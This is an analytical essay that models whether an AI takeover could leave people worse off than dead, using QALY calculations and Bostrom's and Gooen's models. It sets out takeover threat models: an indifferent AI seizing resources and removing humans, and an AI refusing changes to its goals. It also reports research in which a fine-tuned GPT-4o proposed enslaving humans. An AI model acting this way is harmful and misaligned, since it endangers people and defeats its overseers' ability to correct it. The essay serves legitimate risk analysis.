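# Would misaligned AI make a person's expected welfare negative?

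## What it would mean for a person's expected welfare to be negative

A person's expected welfare is the average of how well the rest of their life could go, weighted by probability. It is negative if, on average, being alive would be worse for the person than being dead. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that advanced AI could make ordinary people's expected welfare negative, because AI systems pursuing goals unrelated to human welfare could take control of the world and leave some people alive in conditions worse than death. Others reply that such systems would be more likely to kill people than to make them suffer, and that the chance of a very good life under advanced AI outweighs the chance of a very bad one.

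Nobody can yet observe most of the facts in dispute. But part of the disagreement comes from how people define the terms, especially what level of welfare counts as zero and what they compare a future with AI to.

### Welfare and its zero point

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Calling it negative requires a scale with a zero point. Campbell Brown's *Better than Nothing* describes a common convention in philosophy that sets zero at the wellbeing of a neutral life, so good lives have positive wellbeing and bad lives have negative wellbeing. The same convention works for the rest of a person's life. Zero is then the level at which continuing to live is neither good nor bad for the person, and their welfare counts as zero from the moment of death.

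Death is still a harm when it is scored as zero. Someone who dies with forty good years ahead loses all forty, and the loss is the difference between what those years would have been worth and zero. A negative score, by contrast, means that the person would have been better off dying sooner.

It is less clear where the neutral level lies in practice. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) describes the problem for surveys in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. A neutral point of 5 is principled, since someone who answers 5 is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, but it implies that prolonging the life of anyone who answers 4 harms them. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can answer below 0. Any point between 0 and 5 looks arbitrary.

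The institute, which studies how to measure and improve wellbeing, also asked people directly. In its pilot survey of 128 people, *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, respondents on average placed "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3 and the point of indifference between being alive and being dead at 1.3. The sample is too small to establish either number, but the gap matters because a confined and monotonous life that the person living it would rate at 3 has negative welfare if zero is at 5.3 and positive welfare if zero is at 1.3. The point of indifference fits the definition of welfare zero better, since the definition compares living with being dead. However, fear of dying or a sense of duty to relatives may lower people's answers.

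Philosophers also disagree about whether being alive is good in itself, apart from any good or bad experiences. Some hold that it is, so a life can be worth living even when bad experiences are plentiful. *The Neutrality of Life* rejects this view and argues that a life is worth living only because of the goods it contains. Anyone who thinks being alive is good in itself will count fewer survivors of an AI catastrophe as worse off than dead.

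### QALYs and expected value

Health economists have a unit for such comparisons, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, defines one QALY as one year of life in perfect health. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, the measure combines how long someone lives with their quality of life in that time. Economists multiply each year by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, so ten years at a weight of 0.5 come to 5 QALYs. Some health economists also give weights below zero to states that people judge worse than being dead. QALYs measure health, which is narrower than welfare, but writers on AI have borrowed them as a general unit, and the examples below do the same.

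An expected value is a probability-weighted average, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a patient is considering a risky operation with three possible outcomes. The patient has a 70% chance of a full recovery and 20 healthy years, worth 20 QALYs, and a 20% chance of dying during the operation, worth 0. The remaining 10% is the chance of living ten more years in a state the patient would find worse than being dead. Each of those years has a weight of −0.5, for a total of −5 QALYs. The expected value is 0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5), or 13.5 QALYs. The outcome worse than death lowers the expected value by 0.5 QALYs but leaves it well above zero.

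Now suppose the odds are much worse, with a 2% chance of recovery, an 80% chance of death and an 18% chance of the bad survival. The patient's expected welfare is 0.4 + 0 − 0.9, or −0.5 QALYs. It is negative even though the bad survival is fairly unlikely and death is by far the most likely outcome. Death counts as zero, so the sign depends only on how the good and the bad survival compare after each is multiplied by its probability. If the chance of death rose to 90% and the other two chances halved, the total would be −0.25. Raising the chance of death while shrinking the other two in proportion brings the total closer to zero but cannot make it positive.

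So even if an AI takeover would probably kill everyone, a person's expected welfare could be positive or negative, depending on the small remaining probabilities of other outcomes.

It is also a mistake to treat a positive expected value as a recommendation. An operation with an expected value of 13.5 QALYs would be the worse choice for a patient who could expect 15 without it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a similar comparison for AI, likening humanity to a heart patient who may die in surgery but will eventually die without it.

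### Misaligned AI, takeover and s-risk

A misaligned AI is a system whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misalignment from misuse and systemic risks. Misuse is when people deliberately do harm with AI. Systemic risks arise as AI spreads through the economy and politics, without any one system behaving badly. An AI takeover occurs when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world.

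AI takeover and human extinction are different events, although people often treat them as one. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in a guest post for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports a common claim that most conceivable values, taken to the limit, would entail destroying the human race. If so, nearly everyone's welfare after a takeover would be close to zero. But AI systems in full control could spare some or all people, and the survivors' welfare could be positive or negative.

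The literature on outcomes worse than extinction mostly concerns s-risks, short for suffering risks. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, defines an s-risk as the risk of an outcome with intense suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The definition combines scope, the number of individuals an event affects, and severity, how bad the event is for one of them. Daniel opens with a story from a television series in which a man speeds up time for a single uploaded human mind until it has spent months in solitary confinement. Daniel notes that this is not an s-risk, since the severity is extreme but only one individual is affected.

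An s-risk concerns the total amount of suffering, while a person's expected welfare concerns that person's own prospects, so either an s-risk or negative expected welfare can occur without the other. If everyone now alive flourished for centuries while trillions of artificial minds suffered, an s-risk would have come true, but the expected welfare of each living person would be high. Suppose instead that a takeover killed 999 people in every thousand and left the last one in a condition worse than death. About eight million people would suffer, which is far too few for an s-risk on Daniel's definition, but before the event every person on Earth would have had negative expected welfare given that takeover.

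For the same reason, estimates of s-risk apply only loosely to a person's expected welfare. In DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the concern is that the future might contain an astronomical number of sentient beings, many of whom might have lives dominated by severe suffering. Most of these beings would not be people alive today. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks* guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, counting animals and digital minds as well as people. Even if that guess is right, it compares the bad outcomes with extinction, which scores zero, whereas the sign of a person's expected welfare depends on how the bad outcomes compare with the good ones.

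Ethicists draw a corresponding distinction between judging outcomes only by how they affect people who exist now (the person-affecting view) and judging them by the total value they contain, including the lives of beings who do not exist yet (the impersonal view). Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for the 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds this "single-minded focus on people alive today" uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the vast numbers of people who might live in the far future. The person-affecting view is the right one for asking about a single person's prospects, whatever its merits as a guide to policy.

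### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that AI makes a person's expected welfare negative could mean any of the following:

- (a) Expected welfare is negative given an AI takeover.
- (b) Expected welfare is negative given that someone builds advanced AI at all, averaging over futures with and without a takeover.
- (c) Expected welfare is lower with advanced AI than without it.

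The table shows how they differ. All values are invented and are in QALYs for one person who could expect 40 QALYs if nobody built advanced AI.

| Chance of takeover | Expected welfare if takeover | Expected welfare if no takeover | Average once AI is built | Which claims hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 30.5 | only (c) |
| 20% | −10 | 60 | 46 | only (a) |
| 20% | −300 | 60 | −12 | (a), (b) and (c) |

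In the top row, a takeover kills nearly everyone and treats the few survivors tolerably. Building AI is a bad bet for this person, who gives up 40 QALYs for 30.5 but never faces a future worse than death. Much ordinary worry about AI is about this kind of case. In the middle row, a takeover is worse than death on average, but advanced AI is still a good bet because the benefit from the 80% chance of avoiding a takeover outweighs the loss.

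Claim (b) is much more demanding. With a 20% chance of takeover and 60 QALYs otherwise, the average is negative only if a takeover is worth less than −240 QALYs to the person. That figure is an average that includes the chance of being killed. If the person had a one in ten chance of surviving the takeover, survival would have to be worth less than −2,400 QALYs. An ordinary human lifespan could not reach that total at −1 QALY a year. So (b) requires a high chance of takeover, very long lives, or suffering much more intense than good lives are good. If (b) holds, (c) also holds for anyone whose life without advanced AI would be worth living.

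Bostrom's model is relevant to claim (c) because it compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. It cannot test claims (a) or (b) because it gives only positive quality weights to life before and after superintelligence, so no outcome can fall below zero.

### The argument and the main reply

The question for a single person has been discussed mainly online. Gooen (2018), in the LessWrong post *Critique my model*, put it in nearly the form used here, with a model of how many QALYs a purely selfish individual should expect from scenarios in which artificial general intelligence arrives. An older, related question concerns cryonics, the practice of preserving the bodies or brains of legally dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Story, in *Cryonics*, sets out the standard argument that cryonics is a "no-risk bet" because it cannot leave a person worse off. That argument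 fails if a person could wake to a life below welfare zero.

The case for a negative answer has four premises:

1. The goals of a powerful AI system may be unrelated to human welfare, since (according to the orthogonality thesis) almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. Some people survive a takeover by such a system.
3. Conditions that nobody has optimised for human welfare are mostly bad for the people living in them.
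4. The survivors' lives may be very long, because technology that can keep people alive indefinitely would exist.

The third premise, as a commenter on Gooen's post put it most plainly, is that most environments that keep humans alive but are otherwise unoptimised for wellbeing would probably make people quite unhappy. The argument depends mostly on this premise. If the AI's goals have nothing to do with welfare, that alone is no more reason to expect misery than contentment. The reason offered for expecting misery is that a good human life needs many things to go right at once.

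The fourth premise supplies the magnitude that claim (b) requires, but the same technology would also lengthen good lives in the futures where AI turns out well. A long lifespan therefore makes the total larger without determining whether it is positive or negative. Even if all four premises are true, they support only claim (a). Claim (b) also requires that takeover be likely enough, or its survivors badly enough off, to outweigh everything good that advanced AI might bring.

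The main reply is that an AI indifferent to people would have little reason to keep them alive, so its victims would mostly die and their welfare would count as zero. Gooen suggests that an AI that did keep people alive would more probably do so to make them happy than for any other purpose. If both points hold, survival with negative welfare is a small part of the expected total, and the good outcomes outweigh it.

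## Calculating one person's expected welfare

Whether the good outcomes outweigh the bad ones depends on a few quantities that a short formula can combine. After advanced AI arrives, a person could die, live on with welfare above zero (good survival) or live on with total welfare below zero (worse-than-death survival). The person's expected welfare is then:

expected welfare = (chance of good survival × quality of a year × number of years) − (chance of worse-than-death survival × badness of a year × number of years)

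Death scores zero, so it adds nothing to the sum.

### The condition for a negative sum

The severity ratio is how bad a year of worse-than-death survival is, relative to how good a year of good survival is. At a severity ratio of 5, one bad year cancels five good ones.

Let G and B be the chances of good and worse-than-death survival, L_G and L_B the number of years each lasts, and s the severity ratio. If a year of good survival counts as 1, the formula becomes

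E = G × L_G − s × B × L_B

and E is negative when

s > (G ÷ B) × (L_G ÷ L_B).

If good survival is four times as likely as bad survival and both last equally long, a person's expected welfare is negative only when a bad year is more than four times as bad as a good year is good.

The share of survivors who fare badly is often easier to think about. When all survivors live equally long, the sum is negative if that share exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + s).

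| Severity ratio | Share of survivors faring badly at which the sum is zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 |

Unequal lifespans can change this a lot. A survivor whom an AI merely ignored might live an ordinary lifespan, while people in a good future might live many centuries. If good lives last 1,400 years and bad ones 40, the severity ratio needed for a negative sum is 35 times higher than it would be with equal lifespans. The case for negative expected welfare therefore depends on bad lives lasting roughly as long as good ones, unless the bad lives are extraordinarily bad.

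The severity ratio in the formula is an average over all worse-than-death outcomes, so a small chance of an extremely bad one can raise it well above the ratio for a typical outcome.

### Gooen's model

Gooen's 2018 model estimates what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is worth to a purely selfish person, and it includes both kinds of survival. Gooen built it in Guesstimate, his spreadsheet program for calculating with ranges of values. The model covers only futures in which a single AGI comes to dominate the world. It doesn't compare them with a world without AGI, so it can help estimate whether a person's expected welfare is negative once AGI exists, but not whether AGI makes them worse off.

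Good survival, according to Gooen, requires that the AGI preserve humans, that the person live long enough to see it, and that whoever controls the AGI decide to keep that particular person alive indefinitely. In the discussion below the post, he put the chance of death at about 99.7%, of living on indefinitely in a good way at about 0.25%, and of living on indefinitely in a bad way at about 0.16%. A commenter in the same thread who quoted the model gave the odds of good to bad survival as 2.5 to 1.3, which implies 0.13% for the last figure instead of 0.16%.

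On either figure, good survival is less than twice as likely as bad survival. If both lasted equally long, a severity ratio of 2 would be enough to make the total negative. Gooen nevertheless got a positive total of about 420 QALYs, with a 90% interval from about −300 to 1,600. The interval describes his uncertainty about the expected value, not the range of outcomes for the person, who in this model almost always dies and scores zero. Because the interval extends so far below zero, Gooen's inputs left a real chance that the expected value is negative.

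The total was positive because Gooen believed that bad outcomes were both less likely and less intense than good ones. He wrote that if this belief was wrong, it would matter enormously and might make it quite risky to be alive today. He did not think it was wrong, but he had little evidence either way. When a commenter asked for supporting literature, Gooen could recall few specific works and said that other people in AI safety seemed to share the belief strongly. He later marked the post as somewhat outdated. Its total is also extremely sensitive to how heavily the model discounts distant years.

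### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

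If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The general version allows for differences in the quality of life. Someone who faces a constant annual risk of death m can expect to live 1 ÷ m more years. Write m₀ and m₁ for the annual risk before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ for the quality of a year before and after. Never launching is worth q₀ ÷ m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁ ÷ m₁. Launching is therefore better when

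x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom calculates the highest acceptable risk for several cases:

| Life expectancy after launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The result in the top row comes mostly from long lifespans, which also explain why the result varies less between people than one might expect. A person with 10 years left gains from launching at any risk below 99.3%, and a person with 70 years left gains at any risk below 95%.

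Because the model's quality weights are all positive, its worst outcome is death. Bostrom considers the possibility that some people survive a misaligned superintelligence, but he treats it as a reason to tolerate more risk. The 97% limit applies to the chance of human extinction. The tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher, "plausibly as high as 100%" on the paper's assumptions, because it is far from certain that such a system would kill everyone.

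Suppose misalignment were certain, but one person in thirty survived and lived 1,400 good years. Everyone's life expectancy beforehand would be about 47 years, which is better than 40. But if each of those 1,400 years were as bad as a good year is good, everyone's expected welfare would be about −47 QALYs. Bostrom infers here that people who survived a misaligned AI would benefit from it. People who argue that expected welfare would be negative reject that inference.

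Informal versions of the calculation often leave out outcomes worse than death too. In *Mourning a life without AI*, Jurkovic imagines a button that gives a 60% chance of death and a 15% chance of billions of years in a utopia. Jurkovic would be very scared to press it, but calls its expected value "extremely positive" compared with a normal life. A commenter objected that billions of years of dystopia are also possible. At a severity ratio of 15, even a 1% chance of a dystopia as long as the utopia would cancel the gain. One reply was that making an AI care about humans at all is hard, and that people who managed it could probably also make the AI care in a good way. If so, the chance of bad survival does not rise with the chance of good survival, and may be much smaller than 1%.

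### Bostrom's timing model

Developers could also launch later, when the technology is safer. In Bostrom's model, each year of waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but some people die of ordinary causes before the launch.

The model starts with a catastrophe risk of p₀, which falls by a fixed fraction g each year. The risk at time t is then p₀ × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are

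E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁.

The first part is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch time:

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. Some of the recommended delays are:

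| Annual fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The formula implies that the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), whatever the risk was at the start. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that level is about 19%. Another year of safety work saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away only while the risk is above that level.

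In the rearranged version, the target level of risk stays the same while the actual risk falls, so a three-year wait becomes a two-year wait after a year. This also answers a commenter's worry that the model would imply a new three-year wait every year, so nobody would ever launch.

Bostrom's more elaborate versions add discounting, risk aversion and safety tests, but all of them still treat catastrophe as death. They also assume that safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. In many of them, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom stresses that the best launch date differs between people, since old, ill or unhappy people have less to lose from an early launch.

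### Objections and Bostrom's answers

One commenter on the online version of the paper compared two deals. In the first, superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years of life. In the second, it is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% 1,400 years each. The go/no-go model values these deals equally. The commenter argued that most people would find the second deal horrifying, and that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive to have descendants.

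Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. It was never meant to show that such a risk is "acceptable", and it leaves out important factors such as how benefits are distributed. He added that there may be reasons to treat a lottery that kills a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue. The lottery would also produce very unequal outcomes, which matters to people who care about more than equal chances. The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the optimal launch time in the timing model comes when the risk is still 32%.

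The objection is strong against using the model to set policy. It is weaker when the question is one person's welfare, because someone who does not know whether they would be among the 3% faces the same odds in both deals.

Häggström objects that the paper measures people's welfare and mostly ignores their preferences. He thinks that if people were asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd rather than name 95% or even 1%. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would not require every person on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which Bostrom advances the bold claim that superintelligence should come soon but can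 retreat, when challenged, to the modest claim that the paper only works out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom responded to similar criticisms in the online discussion. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible combination of views and is worth examining separately. On preferences, he pointed out that the paper discusses people's concern for their families. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, and the paper concludes that these effects might roughly cancel out. On consent, he said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He accepted that people might well quote the paper in the misleading way his critics feared.

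These answers are reasonable as far as the calculation goes. People can have strong preferences about humanity's survival that a QALY total does not capture, and a high expected welfare does not give anyone the right to gamble with other people's lives. But neither point changes an individual's expected welfare.

A third objection does affect the sum. Another commenter noted that Bostrom compares ordinary life, long life for everyone and death for everyone, but leaves out the possibility that AI makes things much worse than death for many people. Someone else suggested that Bostrom had deliberately excluded such outcomes as "arcane", but his list of arcane topics, which includes simulations, aliens and digital minds, doesn't include fates worse than death. A further commenter pointed out that people already suffer such fates, and that technology that could cure every disease could also make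 such fates worse.

### Adding worse-than-death survival

As a made-up example, suppose a person has a 50% chance of good survival, a 45% chance of death and a 5% chance of worse-than-death survival. Every survivor lives for Bostrom's 1,400 years, and a good year is worth 1 QALY.

Good survival contributes 0.5 × 1,400, or 700 QALYs. Worse-than-death survival takes away 0.05 × 1,400 × s, or 70s QALYs, where s is the severity ratio. Expected welfare is therefore 700 − 70s QALYs.

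| Severity ratio | Expected welfare (QALYs) | Compared with 40 QALYs without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | better |
| 5 | 350 | better |
| 9 | 70 | better |
| 9.4 | about 40 | about equal |
| 10 | 0 | worse |
| 20 | −700 | worse |

The person would be better off without AI once the severity ratio exceeds about 9.4, and their expected welfare becomes negative once it exceeds 10. These thresholds are close because 40 QALYs is small compared with the 700 at stake.

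The two thresholds move apart if lifespans are shorter. If all survivors lived only 60 years, expected welfare would be 30 − 3s. It would still reach zero at a severity ratio of 10, but AI would be a bad bet for this person even if nobody fared worse than death, because 30 is already less than the baseline of 40. Better medicine without superintelligence would also separate the thresholds. If it raised the baseline to 200 years, and survivors of AI lived 1,400 years, AI would become a bad bet at a severity ratio of about 7.1, while expected welfare would still reach zero at 10.

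The chance of worse-than-death survival matters just as much as its severity. If that chance were 1% instead of 5%, with the chance of good survival still at 50%, the severity ratio would have to exceed 50 for the sum to be negative. At 0.1%, it would have to exceed 500. The answer depends heavily on these small probabilities, and disagreements about them are hard to settle.

The same term can go into Bostrom's models. Let c be the chance that a person who goes through a catastrophe ends up in worse-than-death survival instead of dying. In the example this is one in ten, because 5 of the 50 percentage points of catastrophe are bad survival. If bad survivors live as long as good ones, the highest acceptable risk is Bostrom's original threshold divided by 1 + c × s:

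| c × s | Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% |
| 0.1 | 88.3% |
| 1 | 48.6% |
| 10 | 8.8% |

When c is one in ten and the severity ratio s is 10, the limit drops from 97% to just under 49%. So Bostrom's conclusion that very high risks are worth taking depends on c × s being close to zero. The product could be that small because almost nobody would survive a catastrophe in a bad state, or because such lives would be only slightly worse than death.

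The timing model divides the level of risk at which to launch by the same number. If risk falls by 10% a year and c × s is 1, that level drops from about 19% to about 9%. With a starting risk of 50%, the recommended wait would grow from 9.4 years to about 16. So worse-than-death outcomes can be a reason to wait longer even when they are too unlikely to make anyone's expected welfare negative.

### Expected welfare given a takeover

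The calculation changes if one asks about a person's prospects after an AI takeover has occurred. Let v be the chance of surviving the takeover, b the share of survivors who fare badly and L the number of years that survivors live. Expected welfare given a takeover is

v × L × [(1 − b) − b × s].

The chance of survival changes only the size of the result. Its sign depends on the part in square brackets, which describes how the survivors fare. At a severity ratio of 10, this becomes negative once more than one survivor in eleven fares badly. With lifespans of 1,400 years, some results are:

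| Share of survivors faring badly | Half of people survive | One person in a hundred survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 315 QALYs | 6.3 QALYs |
| 20% | −840 QALYs | −16.8 QALYs |

The claim that a misaligned AI would kill nearly everyone therefore only brings a person's expected welfare close to zero. To show that it is positive, the main reply has to include an argument, like Gooen's, that the AI would mostly treat the few survivors well.

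A low chance of surviving a takeover counts strongly against the broader claim that expected welfare is negative once someone builds advanced AI. It shrinks the expected losses from a takeover, which have to outweigh the expected gains from futures without one. Suppose a takeover has a 50% chance of happening, everyone lives 1,400 good years if it doesn't happen, and every survivor lives 1,400 bad years if it does. If one person in ten survives, expected welfare is negative if the severity ratio is above 10. If one in a hundred survives, the ratio has to exceed 100.

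The chance of survival can also affect the sign indirectly, because different kinds of AI might spare different numbers of people and treat them differently. For example, suppose two kinds of takeover are equally likely. In the first, the AI spares everyone, and 5% of people fare badly. In the second, it spares one person in a hundred, and all of them fare badly. At a severity ratio of 10, the first kind is worth 630 QALYs to a person and the second −140, so the average is 245. Only about 6% of the expected survivors fare badly, because nearly all survivors come from the first kind of takeover. Averaging the two shares, 5% and 100%, without weighting them by the number of survivors would wrongly suggest that about half of survivors fare badly and that the result is deeply negative.

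## Whether AI goals would be indifferent to people

How many people an AI would spare after a takeover, and how it would treat them, depends on its goals. The case for negative expected welfare assumes that these goals would have nothing to do with human welfare. People who assume this usually cite the orthogonality thesis, but that thesis concerns which minds could exist, not which goals AI systems will have. Even if the assumption is right, indifference would mostly lead to death, which counts as zero welfare rather than negative welfare.

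### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could therefore surpass every human at science and strategy even if its only final goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate more digits of pi.

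Bostrom says only that "more or less any" level of intelligence could go with "more or less any" final goal, because he allows for exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong preference for being stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, there could be an agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated. The article's argument for the strong form uses an example in which aliens pay people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and they would still do science, since discoveries would help them make more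 later. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions and could answer them just as well.

Both forms are claims about what is possible, not predictions. Arbital presents the thesis as a claim that at least one suitable agent exists among the possible designs. Bostrom notes that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goal may still be hard to build. The thesis implies that people could build a benevolent AI, and that an AI given the wrong goals would not become benevolent by itself. It doesn't imply how often developers would get the goals right, which could be almost always or almost never.

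Arbital also argues that if a million bits describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so almost any goal should belong to at least one of them. But this gives no estimate of how often training would produce a given goal, because training does not pick minds at random.

The word "orthogonal" adds to the confusion because people use it for two different claims. Bostrom uses it to describe the relation between intelligence and goals. Someone who says that an AI's goals will be orthogonal to human welfare is making a claim about a real system, which needs evidence about how developers train it.

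### From indifference to death

The usual reason for expecting harm from an indifferent AI is instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same means to be useful for very different goals. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any goal is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources.

Even an AI with a modest goal might keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

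With a goal such as calculating digits of pi, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system ranks outcomes only by how many digits it calculates. Whether people are alive or happy makes no difference to the ranking.
2. More energy, matter and computers mean more digits.
3. People use energy and land, and their bodies consist of matter that the system could use. They might also switch the system off or build a rival.
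4. While people are powerful, the system may do best by cooperating with them. Once it can manage without them, it gets more digits by removing them.
5. People die, either because the system kills them or because it takes over what they need to live.

Some of these steps could fail. Bostrom accepts that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks cheap technology or faces equally powerful competitors. The fourth step also depends on how much the AI would give up by sparing people, and that amount affects people's chance of survival.

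*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes a more cautious version of the argument. It estimates about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and a 2022 update raises this to more than 10%. But the catastrophe it describes is humanity permanently losing power, which does not require anyone to die. Showing that AI systems would seek power therefore does not establish what would happen to the people who lose it.

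Nothing in the five steps gives the system a reason to make people suffer. Arbital points out that an AI that took a person apart to make paperclips would do so without considering the value of human life at all, rather than because it held a low opinion of it. Keeping people alive in misery would also use resources that could go to paperclips. People might still suffer if they were useful to the system alive, or if some survived by accident in a damaged world.

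Such exceptions contribute little to expected welfare if they are rare. In a made-up example, an indifferent AI leaves one person in 10,000 alive for 40 years. Nine in ten of these survivors have bad lives, worth −1 QALY per year, and the rest have good lives, worth +1. A person's expected welfare given this takeover is 0.0001 × 40 × (0.1 − 0.9), or −0.0032 QALYs, which is a loss of slightly more than one day of healthy life. A 1% chance that the AI instead gave everyone 1,400 good years would add 14 QALYs, more than 4,000 times the size of that loss.

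Even if most possible AI goals are indifferent to people, these goals contribute almost nothing to a person's expected welfare. Whether that welfare is positive or negative depends mainly on the less likely goals that do concern people.

### The objection from moral realism

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Some of them reject the orthogonality thesis for this reason. They argue that a mind far more intelligent than any human would easily learn mathematics and logic, so it should be able to learn moral facts too. They think it would stop making paperclips once it understood that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

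An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes the objection more intuitive. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. He knows how much the agony will hurt, but his preference still seems irrational. If a fully rational mind could not have this preference, perhaps it could not care about paperclips above everything else either.

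Bostrom replies that the thesis is about intelligence, not rationality in this richer sense. Parfit's man might be irrational and still be excellent at planning. Similarly, an AI might lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral truths, or it might grasp them but have other, stronger desires. Arbital adds that redefining intelligence to exclude such an AI would not make the AI less powerful.

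Arbital also gives a reason to expect goals to survive reflection. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the killings and does not want them to happen. Similarly, an AI that wanted paperclips would judge any change to its goals by how many paperclips would result, so it would refuse to become benevolent.

The objectors can answer that imagining a brilliant AI devoted to paperclips proves little. One can also imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, but anyone who reasons well enough to be a brilliant biologist will probably accept it. Similarly, an AI that can question everything else might question its goals too.

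However, wanting paperclips does not conflict with any observation, whereas rejecting evolution conflicts with evidence that a biologist needs to explain. Reflection can make values more coherent, but many different sets of values are coherent. The objection therefore leaves some chance that intelligence leads to benevolence, but gives little reason to rely on it.

Even a small chance that an AI would discover and pursue what is good would matter to the calculation. Such an AI might look after people, or it might replace them with happier beings if morality required as much happiness as possible. People would then either live well or die, and neither outcome would make their expected welfare negative.

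The thesis would also be false if powerful AI systems could stably hold only some kinds of goal, which might not include benevolent ones. Arbital reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives this significant probability. One possible reason for such a limit is that developers can only supervise goals about what a system directly senses, such as a reward signal.

### Hostile characters in language models

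Language models get whatever goals they have from training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers adjust the model to act as a helpful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more common if a person or an automatic grader scores it highly. Because human writing is full of people's concerns, a model that learns from it may be less likely to ignore people than a mind drawn at random from all possible minds.

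The best-known evidence about how such models go wrong comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that bad behaviour in one narrow task can spread to others, which they called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. According to the press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to train OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans, and others offered violent advice.

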